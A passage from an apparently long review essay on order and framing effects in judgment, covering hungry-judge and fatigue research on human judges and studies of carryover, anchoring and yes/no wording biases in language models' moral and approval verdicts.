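This requires some foresight, and Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about the next case. Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge who stops after the case that takes her past the limit. That case is more likely to be an approval, because approvals take longer. Danziger and colleagues had left out the last 5% of the data from each session because observations there were sparse, which would remove more approvals than rejections. Combined with a slight tendency for neighbouring rulings to agree, this exclusion produced a drop of roughly 15 points in the simulation. Glöckner concludes that the timing of breaks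 could explain a drop of between 15 and 45 points, which leaves part of the original 60 unexplained. Break timing also doesn't easily explain why approval rates were so high first thing in the morning, since judges are unlikely to have postponed many cases overnight.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, examined 804 further rulings from the same setting and included the late cases. Approvals fell from 60% to around 30%, about half the original drop. With controls for the prisoner, the judge and the session, each additional case since the last break reduced the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

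Meier and colleagues also used the new data to test the objections. The decline appeared both among prisoners with a lawyer and among those without one. If judges were putting off long cases, the late cases should have been shorter than the early ones, but they weren't. Removing the last three cases of each session made the decline smaller, but it remained substantial. A prisoner's place in the session therefore probably affected the ruling. Some doubt about the schedule remains because accounts differ. The 2011 paper attributes the order mainly to when the lawyers arrived, whereas officials told the later team that the prison service had set it at random.

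Fatigue is only one possible reason why a case's place in the order matters, and the pattern of approvals counts against it. If approvals are more demanding than rejections, an approval should tire the judge more and make another approval less likely. Meier and colleagues report that Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta reanalyzed the original data and found instead that an approval was more likely after another approval. The new rulings show the same pattern. Similar prisoners may have appeared one after another, or one verdict may have influenced the next.

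### Do other judges show the same decline?

In the United States, a judge decides at a hearing called an arraignment whether to release a defendant before trial or set bail. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, studied 96,318 of these decisions by 41 judges in a large American city. Judges released far more defendants at the beginning of a shift than several hours later, mostly because the defendants and charges were different. After adjustment for those differences, the release rate fell by about 6 percentage points between 10 a.m. and lunch, and by about the same amount in the evening before dinner.

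Judges released defendants at the same rate before and after an hour-long break to rest and eat, and the rate then stayed level until the end of the shift. On the depletion theory, it should have risen after the meal and then fallen again. Judges also agreed with prosecutors' bail requests equally often at all hours, although agreeing would be an easy way to save effort.

A larger decline appeared in the traffic courts of Pulaski County, Arkansas, where a typical arraignment lasts about a minute. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, found that judges dismissed about 30% of charges at the start of a session and under 18% at its end. They found no such decline at trials, which take an hour or two, and no effect on fines. The trial data covered only 1,793 charges, which may be too few to detect a modest effect. If these judges were tired, fatigue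 seems to have affected their decisions most when they decided quickly and a driver who disagreed could still ask for a trial. Hemrajani and Hobert don't claim to know the cause, and they mention that judges might have a quota of dismissals in mind or might feel after several dismissals that a conviction is due.

Some of the better evidence for the effects of fatigue comes from doctors. Shroff and Vamvourellis cite studies in which clinicians ordered fewer cancer screenings and prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics as the working day went on. But these clinicians were failing to do what they already knew was right, and a tired person could do that more often without judging any moral case differently.

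Verdicts can also change over a sequence of cases too short to tire anyone. Meier and colleagues describe research by Plonsky and others on asylum judges who decide at most five cases a day. These judges were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants, the reverse of the parole pattern. In *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects in High-Stakes Legal Decisions*, Plonsky, Chen and colleagues suggest that judges want to be consistent, or at least to appear so, and therefore come to favour the side more likely to get the judges' decisions scrutinized. The lay participants in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* decided only two cases each and still showed order effects. Researchers may therefore have mistaken an order effect for fatigue when they see a trend across a judge's day.

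### Judges who fast

Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India*, found that Muslim judges were more lenient during Ramadan, when they go without food and water from dawn to sunset. This is evidence against the idea that hunger makes judges harsh. The study covered about half a million criminal cases decided by 10,000 judges over fifty years. Muslim judges acquitted about 40% more often during Ramadan than at other times, while non-Muslim judges showed no increase, according to The Vibes' *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient*. Higher courts also reversed fewer of the fasting judges' decisions, which suggests the extra leniency wasn't carelessness.

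The date of Ramadan moves through the seasons, and day length depends on latitude, so Mehmood and colleagues could compare longer fasts with shorter ones. Each additional hour of fasting raised acquittals by about 10%. Wu (2025), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"*, obtained the same result from the original data and code. For the Pakistani judges, it held up under most alternative analyses but lost statistical significance in one that grouped the cases by month. Grouping by month matters because judges in the same month fast for similar lengths of time, so half a million cases provide far fewer than half a million independent tests of the effect of fasting.

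Fasting for Ramadan is also a religious practice, and Mehmood connects the leniency to the ritual's idea of clemency. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hunger, but it shows that going without food doesn't necessarily make a judge harsher.

### Tired people and trolley cases

Court records rarely show which verdict was right, and the cases differ. In an experiment, researchers can tire some participants, leave others rested and give everyone the same dilemma. *Moral fatigue* (2018), by Timmons and Byrne, reports two such experiments, with 196 and 187 participants. People who had just completed a tiring mental task were less willing to permit killing one person to save five.

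This happened when the question focused on the killing, but fatigue made no difference when the question focused on saving the five. In the second experiment, fatigue also changed judgments of good deeds, such as jumping onto railway tracks to rescue someone who has fallen. Fatigue may therefore affect moral verdicts, but a study of this case that asked only about saving the five would have missed the effect.

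A wider set of experiments gives little support for a general effect. Many psychologists expect people to condemn sacrificing one person for several when they judge by quick intuition, and to accept it more often when they reflect. Experimenters have tried to prevent reflection by tiring people, giving them a second task or rushing them, and to encourage it with instructions or a delay. A meta-analysis combined 68 such studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the predicted direction but tiny (g = 0.06, on the same scale as d) and was not quite statistically significant. For comparison, order moved verdicts on Switch by d = 0.62.

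Even that small average may be too high. There were fewer small studies with results against the prediction than expected, probably because researchers did not publish them, and a standard correction for this brought the estimate to −0.02. Seventeen of the measured effects came from experiments that used exhaustion, lack of sleep or stress. Their average was larger than that of the studies using a second task, but it was not clearly different from zero either. The results varied a good deal, so an average near zero could hide real effects in opposite directions.

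Most of these experiments induced brief, artificial fatigue. Dickinson (2026), in *Nighttime Ethics*, instead had 105 young adults make decisions once between 3 and 5 p.m. and once between 3 and 5 a.m. They were much sleepier at night, when their average sleepiness rating was 7.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.0 in the afternoon. In one task, they faced trolley dilemmas in which the trolley threatened other participants' real earnings, and they could pull a lever to divert it from one group's money to another's.

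People answered more slowly at night, but their choices did not detectably change. Dickinson designed the experiment to detect fairly small effects (d = 0.30), though it could have missed smaller ones. The only clear change was in honesty. At night, more people claimed the highest payout for a private die roll, where a lie cost only the experimenter money. They didn't lie more in a coin-flipping task where the money came from another participant. People might respond differently if lives were at stake, since losing money is much less serious than dying.

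No experiment appears to have tested whether tired philosophers judge moral cases differently from rested ones. The nearest evidence comes from Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found that asking philosophers to reflect changed their verdicts but left the order effect just as large. If more thought doesn't reduce the effect, a lack of thought is probably not its main cause, though fatigue might still make it worse.

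### Are hungry judges a reason to use AI in court?

Advocates of AI in law often mention the hungry judge when critics say that algorithms are biased. Chatziathanasiou quotes the economist Jennifer Doleac, who replied that humans are biased too, citing judges who rule less favourably just before lunch. He objects that this makes the courts look so arbitrary that almost any machine would seem an improvement, and that people may then pay too little attention to its risks. COMPAS, for example, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Such a program can disadvantage a racial group even if nobody enters race, because other facts about a person correlate with race. The inner workings of COMPAS are a trade secret, and judges may trust its scores too much.

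If the parole result is an artefact, a government that handed these decisions to an algorithm would take on such risks without solving any problem. Chatziathanasiou also worries about public trust in the courts, because judicial independence partly depends on it. Far-right politicians in Germany have already cited the hungry judge finding to demand less money for judges and harsher sentences for criminals.

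Chatziathanasiou's warning about the hungry judge story is sound, but his conclusion that there is no such effect goes too far. Glöckner claimed only that the effect was overestimated, and the newer parole data make it harder to dismiss the whole decline as an artefact. An advocate of AI could also reply that the cause hardly matters, because a prisoner who stays in prison because of his place in the queue suffers an injustice whether the judge was hungry, tired or influenced by the previous case. The advocate doesn't need the parole study either, since the experiments on order assigned people to sequences at random, so lawyers and scheduling can't explain their results. Chatziathanasiou leaves room for this reply by accepting that human bias can be a valid argument for automated aids.

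The reply is a good one, but it changes what the advocate has to prove. Fatigue may be a small problem, and Meier and colleagues suggest that requiring judges to take breaks might solve it more simply than using a machine, although the meal breaks in the American arraignment court had no visible effect. If the real problem is that verdicts depend on the order of cases, the advocate has to show that a machine's verdicts don't, and its never getting tired is no evidence of that.

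## Does a language model's verdict on one case carry over to the next?

Judging each case in a fresh context rules out carryover, but many people put a long list of cases through a single conversation, which is cheaper. Some uses require several cases in one context. A philosopher who wants a model to compare Switch with Push has to show it both, and an insurer may want to include its past decisions on similar claims. The model's earlier verdicts are then in its context whenever it judges a new case.

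The closest counterpart to the philosophers' experiments would give a model Switch and Push in one conversation and vary which comes first. None of the studies discussed here does that. They use computer code, refund requests, survey questions and writing samples, so they show how carryover works in models but not how large it is on moral dilemmas.

### A run of earlier verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models on three kinds of yes/no judgment: whether a piece of code is ready for use, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is healthy. The models judged 63 items, both alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with their answers. The answers in each history were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. The experiment repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 84,088 calls. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus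 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

Temkit reports an overall effect of d = −0.17 and describes it as a pull toward whichever answer dominates the history, combined with a general drift toward "no". But the study's own formula implies that the models said "no" less often after a mostly-"no" history than when they judged the item alone. The score measures the change in the probability of a target answer, which is "no" after mostly-"no" and balanced histories and "yes" after mostly-"yes" ones. The average score was −0.113 after mostly-"no" histories, −0.101 after balanced ones and +0.053 after mostly-"yes" ones.

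The table converts all the scores to percentage-point changes in the probability of "yes". The last column comes from a statistical model that Temkit fitted to the data.

| Earlier answers in the conversation | All items | Items labelled ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +11 | +21 |
| Half "no", half "yes" | +10 | +16 |
| Mostly "yes" | +5 | +4 |

Every kind of history made "yes" more likely, and a run of "no" answers had the largest effect. Two other results in the study are consistent with this. When GPT-4.1 Nano judged code with no history, it gave "yes" an average probability of 13%, and that probability rose after both kinds of one-sided history. When the same model saw only a forum comment calling a proposal the dumbest idea ever, it rejected the comment in all ten runs, but it accepted the comment in all ten after ten earlier turns with mostly "no" answers.

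Temkit's headline figure, an average shift of 5 percentage points, understates how far the verdicts moved. Shifts toward "yes" count as negative in two of the conditions and positive in the third, so they partly cancel. Counted in one direction, the average shift is about 9 points. The flip rate avoids this problem because it measures how often the most common answer changed when a history was added. It was 15% across all combinations of model, item and history, with 29% for code and 6% for meals.

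Temkit's d is also not comparable with the 0.62 effect of order on people's ratings of Switch, because it divides by how much the shifts varied between items and models, while the human figure divides by how much people's ratings varied. In addition, 7% of the answers were unreadable, mostly because Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 gave conditional replies such as "this depends". Temkit's d would be −0.03 if all the unreadable answers had gone against the effect, and −0.32 if they had all gone with it.

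The effect was about twice as large on items where a model's answers varied most when it judged them alone (d = −0.36) as on items where it always gave the same answer (d = −0.15). But unanimous answers were not a reliable sign that a verdict would hold. The models had also been unanimous on the rejected forum comment, and they were unanimous in about four-fifths of the observations on items labelled ambiguous.

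A run of "no" may make "yes" more likely because the new item contrasts with the facts of the earlier cases. The earlier answers in Temkit's histories were all correct, so a mostly-"no" history consisted mostly of terrible code or abusive comments, and a borderline item may look acceptable next to these. The lifeboat experiment found a similar contrast, as people judged the killing of the apprentice more harshly after reading about a crew that drew lots. But contrast can't be the whole explanation, because it would have made the models stricter after a run of good items, and they became slightly more lenient.

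In a control experiment on code, Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with 50 trivia questions, such as the capital of France. The probability of "no" then fell by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Nano, which could be chance, and by 18 points in Llama 3.2 3B. After 50 balanced judgments, it fell by 30 and 45 points, respectively. So most of the shift came from the earlier judgments rather than from simply having a conversation.

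The shift was about the same after 5 turns as after 50. Temkit did not test shorter histories, so one earlier verdict might be enough to cause it. The result depends somewhat on the model. Llama 3.2 3B's probabilities kept shifting between 5 and 50 turns, by another 4 points after mostly "no" histories and 13 after mostly "yes" histories.

Temkit also concludes that the position of the one-sided turns doesn't matter, because the shift was the same whether five of them came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, came at its end or were spread throughout. But those five turns may have contributed nothing, since the other 45 were balanced judgments and a fully balanced history had produced a shift of about the same size in the same two models.

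### How one word changes the next answer

Temkit's histories changed the earlier cases and answers together, whereas Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, changed only the answer. Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. Each conversation contained two questions about the same topic, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong wrote in the first answer as if the model had given it, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and recorded the model's probabilities for the second answer. The 3,600 ordered pairs of questions covered 120 topics, including foods, animals and social groups. Some questions called for an evaluation, such as whether most politicians are honest.

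Because the two conversations differ in a single token, that token must cause any difference in the second answer. Armstrong calls the difference the coupling of the two questions and measures it in log-odds:

ℓ = log [ p(Yes) / p(No) ]

κ = ℓ(second question, after "Yes") − ℓ(second question, after "No")

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of calling chess mainly a hobby after an earlier "Yes" and an 80% chance after an earlier "No". Then κ = log(1.5) − log(4), or about −0.98. A positive coupling means an earlier "Yes" makes another "Yes" more likely, and a negative one means it makes "No" more likely.

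The inserted word changed the probability of the second answer by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in every model except the very small Qwen3-0.6B, where the change was 71 points and always toward the earlier answer. Simple imitation would produce that pattern, but most models behaved differently. Coupling was positive, meaning that the second answer moved toward the first, in 19% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 36% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 56% for Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an earlier "Yes" usually made the next answer more likely to be "No".

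Some negative coupling is sensible, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But Armstrong's first answers were arbitrary, so the models were adjusting to a commitment they had not made. Consistency also can't explain why the sign of the coupling changed with the instructions. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was told to answer as a random adult in an opinion survey, 12% of the pairs had positive coupling, compared with 81% when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant.

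Armstrong then looked for the coupling inside the models. As a model processes text, it holds a list of numbers for each token and updates the list at every layer. Subtracting the list for "No" from the list for "Yes" gives a direction in the space of possible lists. Each first question has its own direction. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling, with rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. Armstrong averaged the directions over many questions to get one shared direction for each model.

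Armstrong tested whether this shared direction causes the coupling by removing it, setting each token's position along it to the average for ordinary text in the layers where later text picks up the earlier answer. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left between 75% and 106% in the models trained to follow instructions. A "Yes" therefore has much the same effect on a model's internal state whether the question was about chess or politicians.

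The effect of carryover depends mostly on the second question. Adding a fixed amount along the shared direction pushed some answers toward "Yes" and others toward "No". In the original version of Mistral-7B, which had only learned to predict text, no answers moved the opposite way. After the model was trained to follow instructions, the answers to 49% of the questions did. This share also rose in the two other models that Armstrong compared before and after such training, from 0% to 14% and from 21% to 43%. Subtracting a fixed amount from the second answer therefore cannot correct for carryover, because even the sign of the effect varies with the question, the training and the prompt.

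Deleting the direction is an imperfect remedy too, because it changes a model's answers even to questions that follow no other question. After the deletion, Qwen3-1.7B gave the same answer as before to only 60% of these questions, and Qwen3-4B to 66%. The direction seems to carry part of a model's general tendency to say yes, so deleting it to remove the carryover can alter the verdicts one wanted to protect. The deletion hardly harms the ability to predict ordinary text in 18 of the 19 instruction-trained models, provided the first token of the text is left alone.

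In Armstrong's study, the models' first answers were single words without reasons. A model that had written a paragraph condemning Push might be more likely to condemn Switch too, or less likely if its reasons made clear how Switch differs.

### When near-certain answers hide the cause

When reversing the order of two survey questions changes people's answers, the share who answer the two questions differently tends to stay about the same. This regularity in human surveys might help to identify the source of an order effect. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) illustrates it with a 1997 Gallup poll. When the question about Bill Clinton came first, 50% called him honest and 60% said the same of Al Gore. When the question about Gore came first, 68% called Gore honest and 57% said the same of Clinton. Each man's rating moved toward the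 other's when he came second, but the share of people who gave the two men different answers was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

Other researchers found a similar match in 72 sets of survey data, and a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum physics predicts it. Kang proves that a much simpler process would produce it too. In that process, people sometimes repeat their previous answer and otherwise answer as if the question had come first. The match is exact if they repeat equally often in both orders. Finding the match in a language model would therefore not show which process produced it.

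Kang tested whether the disagreement rates matched in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one of Armstrong's models, using 18 pairs of questions asked in both orders. The order had large effects on some pairs, and in the most extreme case it changed the probability of one answer by 99 percentage points. The disagreement rates matched for 5 pairs and differed for 13.

These counts are weak evidence about the cause, because the model was nearly certain of its answers in 17 of the 18 pairs. Some people waver and others don't, so a human disagreement rate such as 22% can stay the same while individual answers change. When a model gives almost every answer with a probability above 99%, the rate is usually close to 0% or 100%, and a single flipped answer can move it from one to the other. Very different processes can produce the same flip. Swapping the option labels A and B also changed whether the disagreement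 rates matched in 4 of the 13 pairs with lettered options. When Kang retested 8 pairs by asking the model to answer as a survey respondent, it was still nearly certain in 7 of them.

Certainty and stability are thus separate. A researcher who asked each question fifty times in one order and got fifty identical answers might conclude that the verdict was firm, even though reversing the order would have produced the opposite verdict just as consistently.

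Carryover can also make a model look steadier than it is. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to seven models released between 2022 and 2024, asking each question either in a fresh context or within one continuous conversation. They also varied the wording of the answer options over three runs. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on 12% of the items when it saw them separately, but on 70% when it could see its earlier answers. The answers it gave in conversation also differed from those it gave separately. The model was following the pattern of its earlier replies, much as people who have answered one version of the disease problem tend to make the same choice in the next. Question order considerably affected Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B but had little effect on the GPT models.

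### Earlier decisions and earlier facts can pull in opposite directions

An earlier case contains both facts and a decision. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, separated the two in tests of recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models had to approve or deny requests for refunds, repairs and insurance payments under written rules. Yao and colleagues chose 65 requests on which one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wavered without past cases. They then showed each request with three near-copies, presented as past cases.

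In one example, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes of showering. The rules cover an advertised amenity that doesn't work but exclude minor inconveniences. DeepSeek approved the refund in 3 of 6 runs when it saw no past cases. When it also saw three weaker claims, such as one about a shower head that sprays slightly to one side, it approved the refund in all six runs if those claims were marked "approve" or had no decision, and in none if they were marked "deny". When it instead saw three stronger claims without decisions, such as one about a flat with no running water, it approved the refund in none of the runs, and in one it called the short supply of hot water a minor inconvenience.

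The table gives the average effects over all 65 requests, in percentage points of approval. For the first column, Yao and colleagues changed the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" and left the facts alone. For the second, they removed the decisions and replaced facts that call for denial with facts that call for approval.

| Model | Changing the decisions to "approve" | Changing the facts to favour approval |
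|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (unclear) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (unclear) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (unclear) | −27.2 |

The first column shows evidence of imitation in four of the seven models. The results for the other three are compatible with no average effect, though the average could hide opposite shifts on different requests. The second column shows contrast in every model. The Claude and GPT models ran with a medium amount of reasoning, so contrast also occurs in models that reason before answering. The contrast grew to about 41 points in both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with a second set of past cases, which changed only the detail in dispute.

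Larger models in each family imitated less, but the contrast effect did not shrink with size. These two effects may also explain the odd direction of Temkit's result. A history of correct rejections contains bad cases, which make the next case look better, and "no" answers, which some models tend to copy. If the contrast effect is stronger than the imitation, "yes" becomes more likely.

Imitation also depended on the cases being very similar. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request under the same rules, the effect of the recorded decisions dropped from about 40 points to 6, an effect small enough to be chance. The contrast with the facts fell only from about 30 points to 17. Imitation fell from 39 points to 22 when DeepSeek was told that past decisions might be wrong and that the written rules decide the case.

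Whether the contrast is a mistake depends on its cause. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model may infer from the stronger claims what the current one lacks, whether or not the rules require it. Alternatively, the stronger claims may lead the model to apply a stricter standard. Their data can't distinguish these explanations. But the written rules stay the same whichever other claims the model sees, so if it reaches opposite decisions on the same claim, at least one must misapply them.

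Three people who had no part in writing the cases also judged a sample of the requests from the rules alone. The two strongest models in the study matched these people's consensus less often when a search program supplied similar past cases, even though the decisions in those cases were correct under the rules. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the consensus in 95% of its decisions without past cases, and its agreement fell by 15 points with them. Claude Opus 5.5's agreement fell by 20 points. This comparison rests on 39 requests. The rules didn't directly settle most of them, so the human consensus is itself a judgment on close calls.

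### Judging the same case again

Carryover can also occur when a model returns to a case it has already judged, as people who use reflective equilibrium constantly do. If the model can still see its old verdict, the new one may not be independent of it.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also labelled the text a revision and gave the number of attempts so far and a previous score. That score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

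Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw these details. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average rating fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average rating fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. These models are older than the ones Yao and colleagues used, and their size did not predict the effect.

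Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number seen beforehand, but the details don't quite fit that description. Showing GPT-4.1 an earlier score changed its ratings markedly, but whether that score was high or low within the failing range mattered little. An anchor should have a larger effect the further it is from the text's true quality. Perhaps the model treated any failing score as a sign that someone had already judged the text to be poor. A test with passing scores would help to decide this, but the experiment had none, and it never showed the score without the other details.

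A second experiment gives clearer evidence of imitation. It used a company's classification data, for which people had supplied the correct labels. When shown a wrong earlier label, the judge changed 10% of its correct judgments to match it. Neither reasoning step by step nor a warning to ignore the earlier evaluation reduced the effect on the numerical ratings.

### What would a model do with Push and Switch?

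In the trolley cases, people who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly. A model that copies its previous verdict would show the same order effect, but one that compares the facts of the two cases might judge Switch more leniently, because diverting a boxcar can seem mild next to shoving a man in front of it.

Yao and colleagues' method would separate the effect of reading an earlier case from the effect of the verdict on it. A researcher could show Push before Switch with the verdict "wrong", with the verdict "permissible" and with no verdict, then repeat the test with the cases swapped and compare the results with verdicts from fresh contexts. If the results for refund requests hold here, the inserted verdict would not affect the largest Claude and GPT models, but reading Push first would make them more lenient about Switch, the opposite of the shift seen in philosophers.

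That is a guess, and there are two good reasons to doubt it. The past refund cases were near-copies of the request, whereas Push and Switch differ in the very feature that moral philosophers argue about. The trolley problem is also so famous that a model may just reproduce the standard answer to each case. An experimenter would need unfamiliar cases with the same structure, on which the model is about equally likely to give either verdict. Otherwise, a model that repeats standard answers could appear free of order effects.

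## Do the order and wording of the answer options change a model's moral verdict?

A fresh context keeps earlier cases out of a model's view, but the wording of the question and the answer options can still affect its verdict. Suppose you are in an important meeting when your roommate runs into serious trouble. You could be asked whether you leave the meeting to help, or whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, language models tend to answer "no" to both questions, even though that rejects the only two options.

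### Saying "no" to both questions

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 in four studies. The first study gave the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed doing nothing, and more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models leaned toward inaction whether or not the action would break a moral rule.

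The models showed a strong preference for inaction on questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 404 Media reports that they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before.

The roommate questions illustrate how to tell omission bias from a bias toward the word "no". For someone already in the meeting, staying means doing nothing. A judge with omission bias says "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying, which is consistent, while a judge biased toward the word "no" says "no" to both. The second study, with 474 people, tested for this by rewording the questions. Most of the models were biased toward "no", so their advice depended on the wording, while people showed no such bias. The third study found the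 same in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two forms of the question, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Of the two biases, the strong preference for inaction is easier to defend. It could reflect a moral view, since some moral philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, even if few people hold that view so firmly. The other bias leads to the verdict that one should neither leave the meeting nor stay in it, which no moral view implies.

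Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their fourth study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed the biases strongly. The version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. This comparison covers only one family of models, but chatbot training could plausibly have this effect because people who rate answers usually see a reply to just one question, so they can't tell that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

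### Which part of the answer moved?

Researchers began collecting models' moral verdicts before they knew much about these effects, and a model's clear preference may come from the format of the question. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer et al., 2023) tested models on both clear-cut and ambiguous moral scenarios. Most models were unsure about the ambiguous ones, but The Decoder notes that several commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude, had clear preferences even there. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' responses. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

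When a model's answer changes, the cause could be the answer's wording, its position on the page or the verdict it expresses. Huang separated these in the summer of 2026 with 1.35 million calls to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models ran in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning Huang requested. Each call started with a fresh context. The twenty dilemmas covered subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing some people to save others, and each required a choice between serving the greater good and following a moral rule. The main results use 18 of them, because some models refused to answer two about a vet.

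Huang's two measures, the stance z and the pull b, work for words as they do for positions. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses a course when "yes" is the endorsing answer, as in "do you approve?". Let p₋ be the probability that it endorses the same course when "no" is the endorsing answer, as in "do you oppose?". Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.3. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2

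b = p₊ − p₋ = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

The model slightly favors the course and has a strong bias toward answering "yes". A researcher would report 90% support after asking only the first question, but 30% after asking only the second.

This b still mixes the word with its position, because "yes" usually comes first. Huang therefore asked each question in both orders. A pull toward the first position favors "yes" in one layout and "no" in the other, so

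b (with "yes" first) = word + position

b (with "no" first) = word − position

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives the pull of the word. Subtracting them and halving gives the pull of the position.

The remaining problem is that "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with letters, so a prompt might ask "do you approve?" with "A" for yes and "B" for no. Huang also swapped the meanings of the letters, the order of the options and the verb ("approve" or "oppose"), which gave eight combinations. Across these, each letter and each position stands for each verdict equally often. A consistent judge affirms exactly half the time, because it must answer no to "oppose" wherever it answers yes to "approve". A model that affirms more often is biased toward the affirmative verdict itself.

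### A bias that balanced questions miss

The table shows three models without reasoning. Negative numbers mean a pull toward "no" or toward the option printed last, and the largest possible pull is 1.

| Model | Overall yes-no bias ("yes" first) | Word | Position | Attachment to affirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 (unclear) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 (unclear) |
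| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 (unclear) | −0.03 (unclear) | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

A bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 said "yes" about one time in twenty, although a consistent judge would have said it half the time. With "no" printed first, its bias is −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49, or about one "yes" in four. These figures cover only 43% of the planned sets of questions because many of the model's answers were unreadable, but the effect is too large for the missing answers to cast much doubt on its direction.

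Someone with no opinion about a plan neither approves of it nor opposes it, and can sensibly answer "no" to both questions. Huang has good evidence that this doesn't explain the results. Models that could answer in their own words nearly always chose a side, and the pull toward "no" largely disappeared when letters replaced the words. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were also both close to undecided on almost every dilemma, yet the pull of the word was −0.70 in one and −0.03 in the other.

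GPT-5.6 Luna looks almost unbiased in the yes/no questions, but when it answered with letters, it affirmed about 57% of the time when asked about approving and about 85% when asked about opposing. The average is 71%, whereas a consistent judge would average 50%, and this gap corresponds to an attachment to affirming of +0.42. The attachment appeared with five different pairs of labels and at all three levels of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar attachment of +0.26 without reasoning. An audit that only balanced the yes/no questions would rank Luna among the best models in the study, although its attachment was the largest of all.

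Huang repeated the experiment with Luna but changed the whole question instead of the verb, so that one version asked about one course of action and the other about its alternative. Luna's attachment to affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which could be chance, and a pull of −0.29 toward "no" appeared in the yes/no questions, where there had been almost none. The same rewording slightly increased the yes-no bias of the two Claude models. The +0.42 therefore describes how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose" and shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

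Every configuration showed at least one bias that was statistically distinguishable from zero, and 20 of the 23 still did under a stricter test that ignored very small effects. The sizeable position effects in Claude models favored the option printed last, whereas both Gemini models favored the first, and some models reversed their preference when the labels changed. No standard correction can therefore fix a verdict that comes from a single version of the question. Counterbalancing the order would not have revealed Luna's main bias.

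### Why a decided model can look robust

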